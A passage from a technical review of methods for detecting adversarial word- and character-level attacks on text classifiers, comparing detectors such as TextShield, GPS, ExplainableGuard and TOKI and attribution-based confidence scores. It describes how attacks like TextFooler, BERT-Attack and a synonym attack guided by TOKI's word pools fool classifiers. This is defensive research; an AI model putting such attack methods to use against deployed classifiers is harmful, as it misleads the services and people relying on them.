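Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted a method that others had used on images. They attacked an LSTM with PWWS, cut or padded each text to 100 words, and computed SHAP values with DeepSHAP, which approximates them for neural networks. Each word gets one value per class, so a news text with four possible topics yields 400 numbers. They trained three kinds of simple detector on these numbers. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores and the published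 scores for FGWS, a detector based on word frequency.

| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – |

The detectors were weakest on SST-2, whose texts are single sentences. The Yelp figures are rough because only 940 texts were available, and a fifth of those were used for testing. On AG's News, the F1 score stopped rising after about 3,000 examples for the random forest and 4,000 for the neural network.

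A linear detector reached an F1 of 0.67 on AG's News, the same score as flagging every text, so no fixed weighting of the 400 numbers separates adversarial from benign texts. When Huber and colleagues plotted the SHAP values in two dimensions, the benign texts formed four clusters, one for each topic, and most adversarial texts fell into a fifth. They took this as a sign that explanations encode the difference between adversarial and benign text. However, the classifier's confidence could produce a similar pattern, for reasons that also apply to the newer detectors.

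### Combining several gradient methods

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines four attribution methods. The first two are plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The third, guided backpropagation, keeps only the positive gradients. The fourth, layerwise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, using a neutral input as a reference. For each method, a small LSTM reads the sequence of word scores and predicts whether the text is adversarial. A final linear layer combines the four predictions.

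The researchers justify the approach by considering an attacker who moves each word's embedding *w* a small step down the gradient of the loss *L*, computed for the label the attacker wants. If *F* is the classifier's output and *r* the step size, the chain rule gives

$$w_i' = w_i - r\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial F}\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}.$$

The last factor is the word's gradient score, so this attack changes high-scoring words most. But the derivation uses scores from before the attack, and a detector has only the scores from after it. If an attack replaces "awful" with a synonym that the classifier ignores, the new word may get a low score even though it is the word that changed. The attacks in the experiments also work differently, choosing among whole words by querying the classifier rather than moving embeddings along a gradient.

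The case for TextShield therefore rests on its test results. Shen and colleagues tested it on BERT with four synonym attacks and three datasets, each time training it on the other three attacks. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 and were on average about 0.03 higher than WDR's. The figures for WDR and FGWS came from earlier papers, so the detectors were not all tested on the same texts. FGWS's results against TextFooler are identical on AG's News and IMDB, so at least one of the copied figures may be wrong.

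Tuck and Verma later reported lower results for TextShield. They could not get the official code, so they rebuilt the detector from the paper. Against TextFooler on IMDB, their version was 87.0% accurate with RoBERTa as the main classifier and 75.6% with DeBERTa, while the original paper reports an F1 of 0.97 with BERT. Either the rebuilt version is missing something from the original or the method depends heavily on the classifier.

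TextShield also tries to correct the texts it flags. It marks every word whose gradient score is above a threshold set between the lowest and highest scores in the text, replaces each with its most common synonym, and reruns the classifier. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. SEM, a defence without a detector, gives all synonyms the same embedding, so swapping them has no effect.

| Texts | No defence | TextShield | SEM |
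|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, unaltered | 92.3 | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 28.0 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| AG's News, unaltered | 94.6 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 45.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, unaltered | 77.7 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers, TextFooler | 10.0 | 64.5 | 62.0 |

TextShield changes the prediction for an unaltered text only after a false alarm, so its four-point drop in accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews is the net effect of those false alarms. SEM lowered accuracy slightly less on unaltered texts and came within 2.5 points of TextShield under attack. A service that can retrain its classifier may therefore gain little from detecting synonym swaps, though one that can't retrain would still need a detector.

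Tuck and Verma mention two more detectors of this kind, both from 2025. One, by Alhazmi and colleagues, uses attribution signals. The other, TextDefense, flags texts based on the dispersion of their word-importance scores, or how unevenly importance is spread across the words. An attack could change dispersion in either direction, since a misspelling can concentrate importance on one word and a rewording can spread it over many.

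### Measuring how far the representation moves

GPS, the detector from which the running example comes, measures the classifier's internal representation instead of its output. Tuck and Verma presented it at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2026. It works in five steps:

1. Rank the words by importance. The most accurate version uses gradient scores.
2. Replace each of the *K* highest-ranked words in turn with a mask token, leaving the other words in place. The main experiments use *K* = 20.
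3. Represent each version of the text by the average of its token vectors in the last layer, and measure how far this average moves from that of the full text.
4. Write down the importance and the movement for each masked word at its position in the text, with zeros for all other words.
5. Give this sequence of number pairs to a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, which labels the text benign or adversarial.

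The movement in step 3, which the paper calls sensitivity, is a cosine distance. With **e** for the representation of the full text and $\tilde{\mathbf e}_k$ for the one with word *k* masked,

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{\mathbf e \cdot \tilde{\mathbf e}_k}{\lVert \mathbf e \rVert\,\lVert \tilde{\mathbf e}_k \rVert}.$$

In "The film was severely terrible", masking "film" gives a sensitivity of 0.010, "severely" 0.012 and "terrible" 0.028. Masking "awful" in the original review gives 0.014.

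The experiments cover 18 combinations of three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, each with 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. With gradient ranking, mean sensitivity was 0.014 on benign texts and 0.028 on adversarial ones. Sensitivity was higher on adversarial texts in 88.9% of the experiments.

The next table gives detection accuracy in percent. The first four columns of figures show results for versions of GPS that choose the words differently. "Attention" follows the attention weights through the layers, and Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by gradients. "Sharpness" is a detector that computes no word scores.

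| Dataset, classifier, attack | Random words | Attention | Grad-SAM | Gradient | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, RoBERTa, BERT-Attack | 71.7 | 71.4 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| AG's News, RoBERTa, TextFooler | 77.5 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| AG's News, RoBERTa, DeepWordBug | 78.1 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 86.0 |
| AG's News, DeBERTa, BERT-Attack | 72.9 | 74.4 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 78.6 |
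| AG's News, DeBERTa, TextFooler | 79.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 83.2 |
| AG's News, DeBERTa, DeepWordBug | 78.2 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 81.2 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa, BERT-Attack | 74.1 | 75.5 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 87.3 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa, TextFooler | 84.6 | 84.6 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa, DeepWordBug | 93.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 81.3 | 85.9 |
| IMDB, DeBERTa, BERT-Attack | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 79.7 |
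| IMDB, DeBERTa, TextFooler | 73.1 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 85.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| IMDB, DeBERTa, DeepWordBug | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 96.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa, BERT-Attack | 69.4 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 91.0 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa, TextFooler | 77.4 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 91.2 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa, DeepWordBug | 78.1 | 77.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| Yelp, DeBERTa, BERT-Attack | 77.2 | 80.4 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 90.5 |
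| Yelp, DeBERTa, TextFooler | 77.1 | 77.3 | 86.5 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Yelp, DeBERTa, DeepWordBug | 79.3 | 81.5 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Average | 77.5 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

The paper's summary reports an accuracy of over 85%, which holds for the average and for 13 of the 18 configurations with gradient ranking. The other five all involve BERT-Attack, whose replacement words fit their context best.

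GPS kept over 98% of its performance against BERT-Attack on RoBERTa when it masked five words instead of 50, so a service could check a text with one gradient computation and six passes through the network. However, GPS needs access to the classifier's internal vectors, which an outside user of a commercial model usually lacks.

Tuck and Verma discarded altered texts that failed to fool the classifier, so every altered text in the test set is also an error. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing TextFooler's style of substitution rather than the classifier's mistakes. Testing it on texts that the same attacks altered without changing the classifier's prediction would show which of the two it detects. If it detects only odd substitutions, a service using it to catch wrong predictions would get unnecessary alarms on altered texts that the classifier had handled correctly.

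### What the choice of words contributes

The most surprising result is that GPS finds nearly the same gap in sensitivity when it masks random words. Adversarial texts were 1.88 times as sensitive as benign ones with random masking, and 1.93 times as sensitive when gradients chose the words. Hiding almost any word thus moves the representation of an adversarial text about twice as far as that of a benign one. The instability seems to belong to the whole text, not just the altered words, as Tuck and Verma also conclude. In short texts, masking altered words by chance may contribute to the gap, since 20 random words are about half of a typical news item and will usually include some altered ones.

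Gradient ranking nevertheless detected much better than random selection, with an average accuracy of 88.5% against 77.5%. The gain could come from masking better words, from the gradient values themselves, or from both, because the BiLSTM also receives an importance score with each sensitivity value, and the random version sets that score to 1 for every word it picks. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by masking random words but still supplying their gradient scores.

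In Tuck and Verma's tests on AG's News with RoBERTa and TextFooler, Integrated Gradients detected less accurately than plain gradients, even though it avoids the flat regions where plain gradients vanish. Its accuracy was 79.8% with ten integration steps and 82.3% with 100, compared with 88.7% for plain gradients. Going from ten to 100 steps raised recall from 0.82 to 0.92 but hardly changed the method's ability to locate the altered words, so something else must have improved detection.

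To measure how well a ranking locates the altered words, they used normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is 1 when all the altered words come first and falls as those words move down the list. They then correlated NDCG with detection accuracy across the four ways of choosing words and all configurations.

| Configurations | Rank correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
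| BERT-Attack | 0.66 | < 0.001 |
| TextFooler | 0.52 | 0.010 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.10 | 0.63 |
| AG's News | 0.90 | < 0.001 |
| Yelp | 0.72 | < 0.001 |
| IMDB | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Rankings that find the altered words also give better detection of the two word-level attacks, but not of DeepWordBug's character edits. Tuck and Verma conclude that detection of character edits works through a different mechanism. The accuracy table partly supports this. On IMDB, random masking detected DeepWordBug with an accuracy of about 93%, so detection hardly depended on locating the misspellings. Misspellings that break into many fragments may disturb the representation of the whole review.

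The lack of correlation could also come from pooling the datasets. NDCG is lowest on IMDB because altered words are harder to find in long texts, but DeepWordBug was easiest to detect there. Pooling IMDB with the other datasets therefore pairs low NDCG with high accuracy, which could hide a positive relationship within each dataset. On Yelp and on AG's News with RoBERTa, gradient ranking beat random word selection against DeepWordBug by 11 to 15 points, so good word choice may still matter for character edits.

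Even the strong correlations are across methods rather than individual texts. Gradient ranking is better than attention at both finding altered words and detecting attacks, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The correlations don't show that GPS detects an attack on a particular text because it found the altered word.

### Confidence hidden in the word scores

Attribution scores can contain information about the classifier's confidence, which makes the results of all three trained detectors harder to interpret. SHAP values add up to the difference between the output for a text and a fixed average, so the detector of Huber and colleagues could recover each class's probability from the sum of 100 values. The confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Finding the highest of four values is not a linear operation, which may be one reason the linear detector failed on AG's News.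 The link between attribution scores and confidence would also explain why adversarial texts formed their own cluster, if the classifier split its probability mainly between two topics on many of them.

Gradients carry the same information in their size. With two classes, let *g* be the lead of the predicted class in logits, *p* its probability and *L* the cross-entropy loss for that class. Then

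$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla g, \qquad \nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla g.$$

TextShield's plain gradient scores use the first quantity, and GPS's gradient scores use the second. If confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.60 while the logit gradients stay the same size, the first becomes about 12 times as large and the second 20 times. A detector trained on such scores may therefore partly learn to flag low confidence, which the service can read directly from the classifier. The Grad-SAM version of GPS uses gradients of the logit, which lack this dependence on confidence, and it was about four points less accurate on average than the gradient version. This is consistent with the gradient version relying partly on confidence, but Grad-SAM's lower accuracy could also arise because it ranks the altered words less well.

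A plain confidence threshold is an attractive shortcut against attacks that stop at the first change of label. On a balanced set of AG's News texts, the threshold that Yin and colleagues tested against TextFooler would be 92.5% accurate, compared with 88% to 89% for GPS on the same dataset and attack. On Yelp, the threshold would be 82% accurate, compared with 90% to 92% for GPS. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different classifiers, but they suggest that word masking adds a good deal on some tasks and perhaps nothing on others. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Tuck and Verma compare their detectors with a plain confidence threshold. That comparison would be informative, and a test restricted to confident errors would be more so.

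### New datasets, new attacks

A detector in use will meet texts and attacks it was not trained on. Huber and colleagues trained detectors on one set of reviews and tested them on another. Training on Yelp gave an F1 score of 0.71 on IMDB and 0.66 on SST-2. Training on IMDB gave 0.56 on SST-2, and training on SST-2 gave 0.42 on IMDB. The researchers call the Yelp results promising because they are close to those of FGWS, but only the 0.71 on IMDB is above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything.

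GPS transferred much better between datasets. Its F1 score on IMDB was 0.88 after training on Yelp, compared with 0.90 for a version trained on IMDB. In the other direction, it was 0.86, compared with 0.88. Both datasets contain reviews with two classes, so these results are weak evidence of how well GPS would transfer from reviews to news. GPS also transferred well between main classifiers, with an F1 of 0.83 from RoBERTa to DeBERTa and 0.88 from DeBERTa to RoBERTa.

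Changing the attack between training and testing reduced performance the most. The table lists the F1 scores of GPS on IMDB and Yelp by training attack and test attack.

| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.943 | 0.649 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.844 |

Training on TextFooler works nearly as well against BERT-Attack as training on BERT-Attack itself, since both replace whole words. Training on DeepWordBug works much less well, with an F1 of 0.649, slightly below the score for flagging every text, assuming the test set was balanced. Tuck and Verma attribute this difference to attack strength. DeepWordBug is the easiest of the three to detect, and a detector trained on easy cases fails on hard ones. Tokenization may also contribute, because GPS tends to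 give higher importance scores to words that split into several tokens. A detector trained on misspellings could depend on these high scores, whereas BERT-Attack's replacements are ordinary words that are often a single token.

TextShield fell less far in the same test, from 0.807 when trained on BERT-Attack to 0.729 when trained on DeepWordBug.

### Detectors that compute no word scores

The sharpness detector asks how much the loss for the predicted label can rise when one moves all of a text's embeddings by a small distance. With *ε* for the largest allowed distance,

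$$S(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla L(x) \rVert.$$

The approximation on the right holds for small distances. It shows that sharpness uses the same gradients as GPS's ranking but combines them into one number for the text instead of one per word. It also contains the factor 1 − *p*, so sharpness too partly measures confidence. Comparing sharpness with GPS therefore shows what GPS gains by keeping the words separate and masking them.

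On average, GPS is about three points more accurate than sharpness, and nearly all of that gain comes from character edits. Against DeepWordBug, which edits characters, GPS averaged 92.9% and sharpness 84.9%. Against TextFooler, GPS averaged 89.4% and sharpness 87.0%. Against BERT-Attack, sharpness averaged 85.1% and GPS 83.2%, and sharpness scored higher in four of the six configurations. Word-level information seems to help most when the altered words look least like ordinary text.

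The sharpness detector applies a fixed threshold instead of learning patterns from a particular attack. Its F1 score against BERT-Attack was 0.839 regardless of which attack was used to set it up, while GPS fell to 0.649 after training on DeepWordBug. The sharpness detector performs worse when the dataset or classifier changes. With the threshold set on Yelp, its F1 fell from 0.91 on Yelp to 0.76 on IMDB, because normal sharpness differs between datasets.

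FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) detects synonym attacks by looking for rare words. Common words have few common synonyms, so the replacements tend to be rarer than the originals. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, its F1 score ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. It nearly matched TextShield against PWWS on Yelp reviews, scoring 0.91 to TextShield's 0.92, but scored 0.21 lower than TextShield against an improved version of GeneticAttack on AG's News. Shen and colleagues attribute its failures to replacements that are about as common as the original words.

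### Paraphrases

Few results exist for paraphrase attacks. The tests of GPS and the SHAP-based detector include only word substitutions and character edits. Shen and colleagues designed TextShield for word-level attacks and cover sentence-level attacks only in an appendix. Huber and colleagues expect their method to be weak against attacks that reword whole sentences or use negation.

WDR scores can fail to reveal a wrong label, as in the reworded review "This was a truly dreadful movie". In the invented figures used earlier, the classifier labels it positive by a logit lead of 3.5. Hiding "truly" reduces the lead to 1.0, hiding "movie" reduces it to 2.0, and hiding "dreadful" raises it to 4.0. No WDR score is negative, so the review looks like one whose label has plenty of support. If the error came from many small style cues instead of two strong ones, hiding any one word would barely change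 the lead.

GPS might do better, because the representation of an adversarial text moves further even when the masked words are chosen at random. A paraphrase that only just changes the label should show the same instability if the cause is closeness to the decision boundary, but a fluent paraphrase would not if the cause is words that fit badly into their sentence. GPS's accuracy fell from 92.9% for misspellings to 89.4% for synonyms and 83.2% for replacements chosen to fit the context, which suggests that fluency makes an attack harder to detect.

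### Asking a language model to find the edits

A language model can check a text directly for signs of tampering. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instructs DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to inspect a text at four levels. The model looks first for look-alike letters, invisible characters and typos, then for unusual synonyms and inserted or missing words, then for odd sentence structure, and last for shifts in meaning. It then decides whether the text is adversarial, writes a cleaned version and explains its changes.

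The researchers protected GPT-3.5 in this way against PromptAttack, in which a language model writes the adversarial text. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that the attack changed. "With examples" is a stronger version of the attack whose prompt includes examples.

| Task | Attack | No defence | ExplainableGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | Standard | 56.0 | 40.9 |
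| SST-2 film reviews | With examples | 75.2 | 48.6 |
| Whether one text implies another | Standard | 34.3 | 13.2 |
| Whether one text implies another | With examples | 36.1 | 10.3 |
| Whether two questions match | Standard | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| Whether two questions match | With examples | 17.3 | 14.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | Standard | 38.7 | 30.1 |

The defence helped most on textual implication, where it prevented well over half the errors, and least on matching questions. On short film reviews, the stronger attack still succeeded almost half the time. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that LLAMOS, another defence based on a language model, does better on some of these tasks, and they present the explanations as their main contribution. Models newer than these two would probably find more of the edits, though an attacker could also use a newer model.

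These figures measure how well the system corrects adversarial texts, not how well it detects them. The system labels each text as adversarial or benign, but the paper doesn't report how often it wrongly flags benign texts. Its examples suggest that such errors could be harmful. In one film review, the model changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" because the rest of the review was favourable. That undid an attack, but the same reasoning would reverse the opinion of a genuine reviewer who liked much of a film but hated it overall.

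Two people rated the explanations for 40 successful corrections on a scale from 1 to 5. With step-by-step reasoning, clarity averaged 4.09, compared with 2.99 without it, and the share of cases in which raters trusted the system enough to deploy it rose from 42.5% to 72.5%. A case counted as trusted if either rater said yes, which raises both percentages. The raters judged whether the explanations were clear and useful, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity.

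Some of the published explanations are plausible but wrong. One is that "gaol" is a homophone of "goal", but it is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way. Another is that someone probably misspelt "girl" as "gurl" to get past child safety filters, but the attack was meant to change an answer about textual implication. The language model never examines the classifier it protects, so it can explain what looks odd in the text but not why the classifier reached its answer. It can flag a harmless typo as readily as one that changed the prediction.

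## Deciding when a confident prediction should not be trusted

A detector of manipulated text looks for tampering, which most services care about only indirectly. A moderator who sees a review with a confident label needs to know whether the label is right. A security team wants to know whether someone tampered with the text, and a developer may want to know whether the label was based on sensible evidence. Studies often use the word "trustworthy" for all three questions, although their answers can differ for the same text.

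### Manipulation, error and unsound reasons

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon review that a BERT classifier correctly labelled negative with high confidence. According to LIME, the most influential words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Nobody had altered the review and the label was right, so neither a manipulation detector nor an error detector should flag it. The poor reasons for the label still mattered, because when the researchers removed some of those words, the classifier labelled the review positive, even though "too slow" and "give up" were still there. Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review turned a confident correct prediction into a wrong one.

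The researchers also manipulated the negative review by swapping in synonyms, but its label stayed correct. The table adds three examples from earlier sections.

| Text and prediction | Manipulated? | Wrong? | Reasons look unsound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon review, labelled negative because of "back" and "through" | No | No | Yes |
| The same review after the failed synonym attack | Yes | No | Yes |
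| "If the shop closed, the manager went home", taken to imply that the shop closed | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The film was severely awufl", labelled positive because of "awufl" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The cast is charming but the film is awufl", labelled positive because of "charming" | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is the hardest case for a check on reasons, because "charming" is a good reason to call a review positive. A person who saw only the label and the highlighted word would find nothing wrong.

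### Checking whether the influential words make sense

Nguyen Tung and colleagues built TOKI, a program that replaces the person who reads explanations. It checks whether the words that led to a prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class.

TOKI first builds a list of keywords for each class. It explains the classifier's correct predictions on training texts, pools the influential words and groups them by the similarity of their embeddings. It then keeps the groups that are close in meaning to the class name. For a new prediction, TOKI matches each influential word to the most similar word in the pool and checks whether that word is a keyword. With $s_i$ for the importance of word *i*, and $r_i$ equal to 1 if the word is related to the class and 0 if not, TOKI accepts the prediction when

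$$\sum_i s_i r_i \;\ge\; \sum_i s_i (1-r_i).$$

Six embedding methods vote on each word, which reduces the influence of any one method's biases.

The keyword list is essential to TOKI. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues removed the keyword step, TOKI rejected nearly all the well-reasoned predictions about hateful posts. Its forerunner, TOWER, compared each influential word directly with the class name. In *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) tuned TOWER on about 1,600 models, some trained on deliberately noisy data, but it performed poorly on 328 explanations that people had labelled.

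The researchers tested TOKI on about 8,000 predictions with labels based on human judgments. For roughly two thirds of these, people had highlighted words in the text rather than judging the prediction itself, and the researchers counted the reasons as sound if at least half the explanation's words were among those highlighted. The table compares TOKI, using LIME, with a rule that rejects every prediction whose confidence is below 0.9. "Accept all" is the accuracy of a rule that never rejects anything, calculated from the published counts. The last two columns give specificity, the share of badly reasoned predictions that each method rejects. All figures after the counts are percentages.

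| Texts | Predictions | Badly reasoned | Accuracy: accept all | Accuracy: confidence | Accuracy: TOKI | Specificity: confidence | Specificity: TOKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 47 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 34.0 | 63.8 |
| Posts on mental health | 1,945 | 739 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| Hateful posts | 3,306 | 304 | 90.8 | 64.0 | 93.3 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
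| Software issue reports | 2,232 | 45 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 20.0 | 68.9 |
| Mixed set, newly labelled | 245 | 19 | 92.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 10.5 | 73.7 |

TOKI finds between 64% and 78% of the badly reasoned predictions and wrongly rejects 3% to 6% of the others. Accuracy is a poor measure of its value, because accepting every prediction is more accurate on the issue reports and equally accurate on the mixed set. On the issue reports, TOKI catches 31 of the 45 badly reasoned predictions but also rejects about 81 sound ones. The paper's detailed results show relative accuracy gains of 1% to 46% over the confidence rule. The 142% gain given in the abstract cannot be right, because the rule is already correct at least 61% of the time.

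Confidence was close to chance at separating sound from unsound reasons on most of the datasets, and worse than chance on the mixed set. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.8 or more, 2% to 29% were badly reasoned, depending on the dataset. Above 0.9, the range was 1% to 24%.

These figures don't measure how often confident predictions are wrong, because Nguyen Tung and colleagues removed every wrong prediction before the test. They reasoned that once a prediction is known to be wrong, the error matters more than the explanation. TOWER's test also excluded wrong predictions. In a live service, no one knows in advance which predictions are wrong, so TOKI would have to assess those too. It might reject the review labelled positive because of "awufl", but it would probably accept the one labelled positive because of "charming".

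The researchers showed that attackers can exploit weak reasons for a prediction by using TOKI's word pools to choose synonyms that the classifier associates only weakly with the right class, or strongly with a wrong one. On IMDB film reviews, this attack succeeded 80% of the time and changed 7.5 words on average, compared with 65% and 9.8 words for A2T, an earlier synonym attack. Changing "banal" to "insipid" was enough to make the classifier mislabel one negative review.

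The result of a plausibility check also depends on the attribution method and the model that made the prediction. *Feature salience* (2026) argues, based on images, that salience drives attribution scores, and disputes the common assumption that features with high scores are informative for the task. An odd word in an explanation could then reflect a fault in the attribution method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared tree-based, linear and neural models and found that models with equivalent predictions can have very different attributions. Replacing one accurate classifier with another could therefore change how many predictions a plausibility check rejects, even if the number of errors stays the same.

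### Withholding predictions

A service can respond to a doubtful prediction by abstaining, which means withholding it or passing the text to a person. Abstention turns the quality of a warning score into a practical trade-off. If the service acts only on predictions whose score $s_i$ is at least *t*, its coverage is the share of predictions it acts on, and its risk is the share of those that are wrong:

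$$\mathrm{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t], \qquad \mathrm{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}.$$

A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other as *t* varies. With a good score, risk falls steadily as the service becomes more selective.

Confident errors can make the error rate rise as a service withholds more of its least confident predictions. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and the errors rank second, ninth and tenth by confidence. Acting on all ten gives an error rate of 30%. Withholding the two least confident predictions reduces it to 12.5%, but acting on only the top five raises it to 20%, and acting on only the top two raises it to 50%. If a better confidence score moved the error in second place to eighth, the service could act on the top seven predictions without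 a mistake. Temperature scaling can't do this with two classes because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Turning attributions into a confidence score

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early score of this kind for images. Their method changes the features with the highest attributions and measures how often the label survives. With $A_j$ for the attribution of feature $x_j$, it selects features with probability

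$$P(j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|},$$

sets them to a neutral baseline value, and runs the classifier again. The confidence score is the share of these altered inputs that keep the original label. Dividing by $x_j$ estimates how sensitive the output is to that feature, on the assumption that the attribution is roughly linear and adds up to the full change in output.

This reasoning suits attacks that concentrate evidence in a small part of the input. An adversarial patch, for example, is a small printed pattern that dominates an image classifier's decision. In a related poster, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, masking the top 0.4% of attributions changed the labels of nearly 80% of the images that contained such a patch.

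The score was less convincing as a rule for abstention. Jha and colleagues applied a classifier trained on handwritten digits to pictures of clothing, so every answer was wrong. Accepting only predictions that scored above 0.85 would withhold 30% of the ordinary digits and still let through 19% of the clothing pictures. The researchers compared their score with a recalibrated one on rotated digits but not on attacked images, so its gain over ordinary confidence under attack is unknown.

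The method would need changes for text, because a word's embedding is a list of numbers and the ratio $A_j/x_j$ has no obvious equivalent. One could hide one word at a time, chosen with a probability proportional to its attribution. If "awufl" had 80% of the total attribution in the misspelt review, and only hiding that word changed the label, the score would be 0.2. But "This was a truly dreadful movie" would get a score of 1, because in the figures used earlier, hiding any single word leaves its wrong label unchanged.

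*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers using this score to monitor safety-critical software. It notes that developers would have to justify assuming that the attributions are accurate, and that a system would probably also need a separate check on its environment.

### Learning when an answer is wrong

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested whether attributions help predict errors. They applied RoBERTa models trained for one task to unfamiliar data. They then trained a second classifier, which they call a calibrator, on 500 labelled examples to predict whether each answer was right.

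Most of the tests use question answering, in which the model picks a phrase from a passage. The SQuAD-Adv dataset adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. The calibrator receives the model's probabilities and the total attribution on different kinds of words, such as proper nouns in the question. An answer is less likely to be right if the name that the question asks about had little influence on it.

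The table shows how well different scores rank the answers. Its main measure is the area under the curve of answer quality against coverage, on a scale from 0 to 100. Answer quality is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The last column gives the quality of the top-ranked quarter of answers on SQuAD-Adv, where the average over all answers is 68.0.

| Information used | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Top quarter, SQuAD-Adv |
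|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 72.4 |
| Top five probabilities and text lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 81.4 |
| The same, plus kinds of word in the text | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 82.9 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 92.3 |

Confidence was nearly useless on SQuAD-Adv, since the most confident quarter of answers was only slightly better than average. Adding attributions raised the area under the curve by 6.4 points there, compared with 1.1 and 1.6 points on the two datasets without planted sentences. This is good evidence that, at least for this attack, attributions can help detect errors that confidence misses.

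The attributions added much less on two classification tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question and recognising paraphrases. They raised the calibrator's accuracy from 74.0% to 75.0% on the first task and from 71.8% to 73.6% on the second. On the first task, the calibrator relied mostly on simple properties of the text. On the second, a calibrator that used only the model's class probabilities already reached 71.5%. These datasets contained no attacks, and the original model was close to guessing on both, so the results are weak evidence of how attributions would perform on a good classifier under attack.

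The large gain on SQuAD-Adv also depended on the calibrator's training data. Calibrators trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA scored about 69 on SQuAD-Adv, slightly below plain confidence. When Ye and Durrett added ordinary SQuAD questions to both the training data and the SQuAD-Adv test set, the calibrator with attributions scored about 91 without training on the attack, while confidence scored 85. Familiar, unaltered examples may therefore matter as much as examples of the attack.

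For a service that can retrain its model, further training is a better option than a calibrator. Training the question-answering model further on the same 500 examples raised the score on SQuAD-Adv to 92.7, well above the calibrator's.

*CATfOOD* (2023) extended the approach by trying attention-based and gradient-based attributions alongside LIME and SHAP, and by giving the calibrator the internal representations of the important words as well as their grammatical categories. It also measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the explanations.

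### Averaging stability and fidelity

A simpler proposal combines the two explanation measures with fixed weights. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define a trust score

$$T(x) = \alpha R(x) + \beta F(x), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

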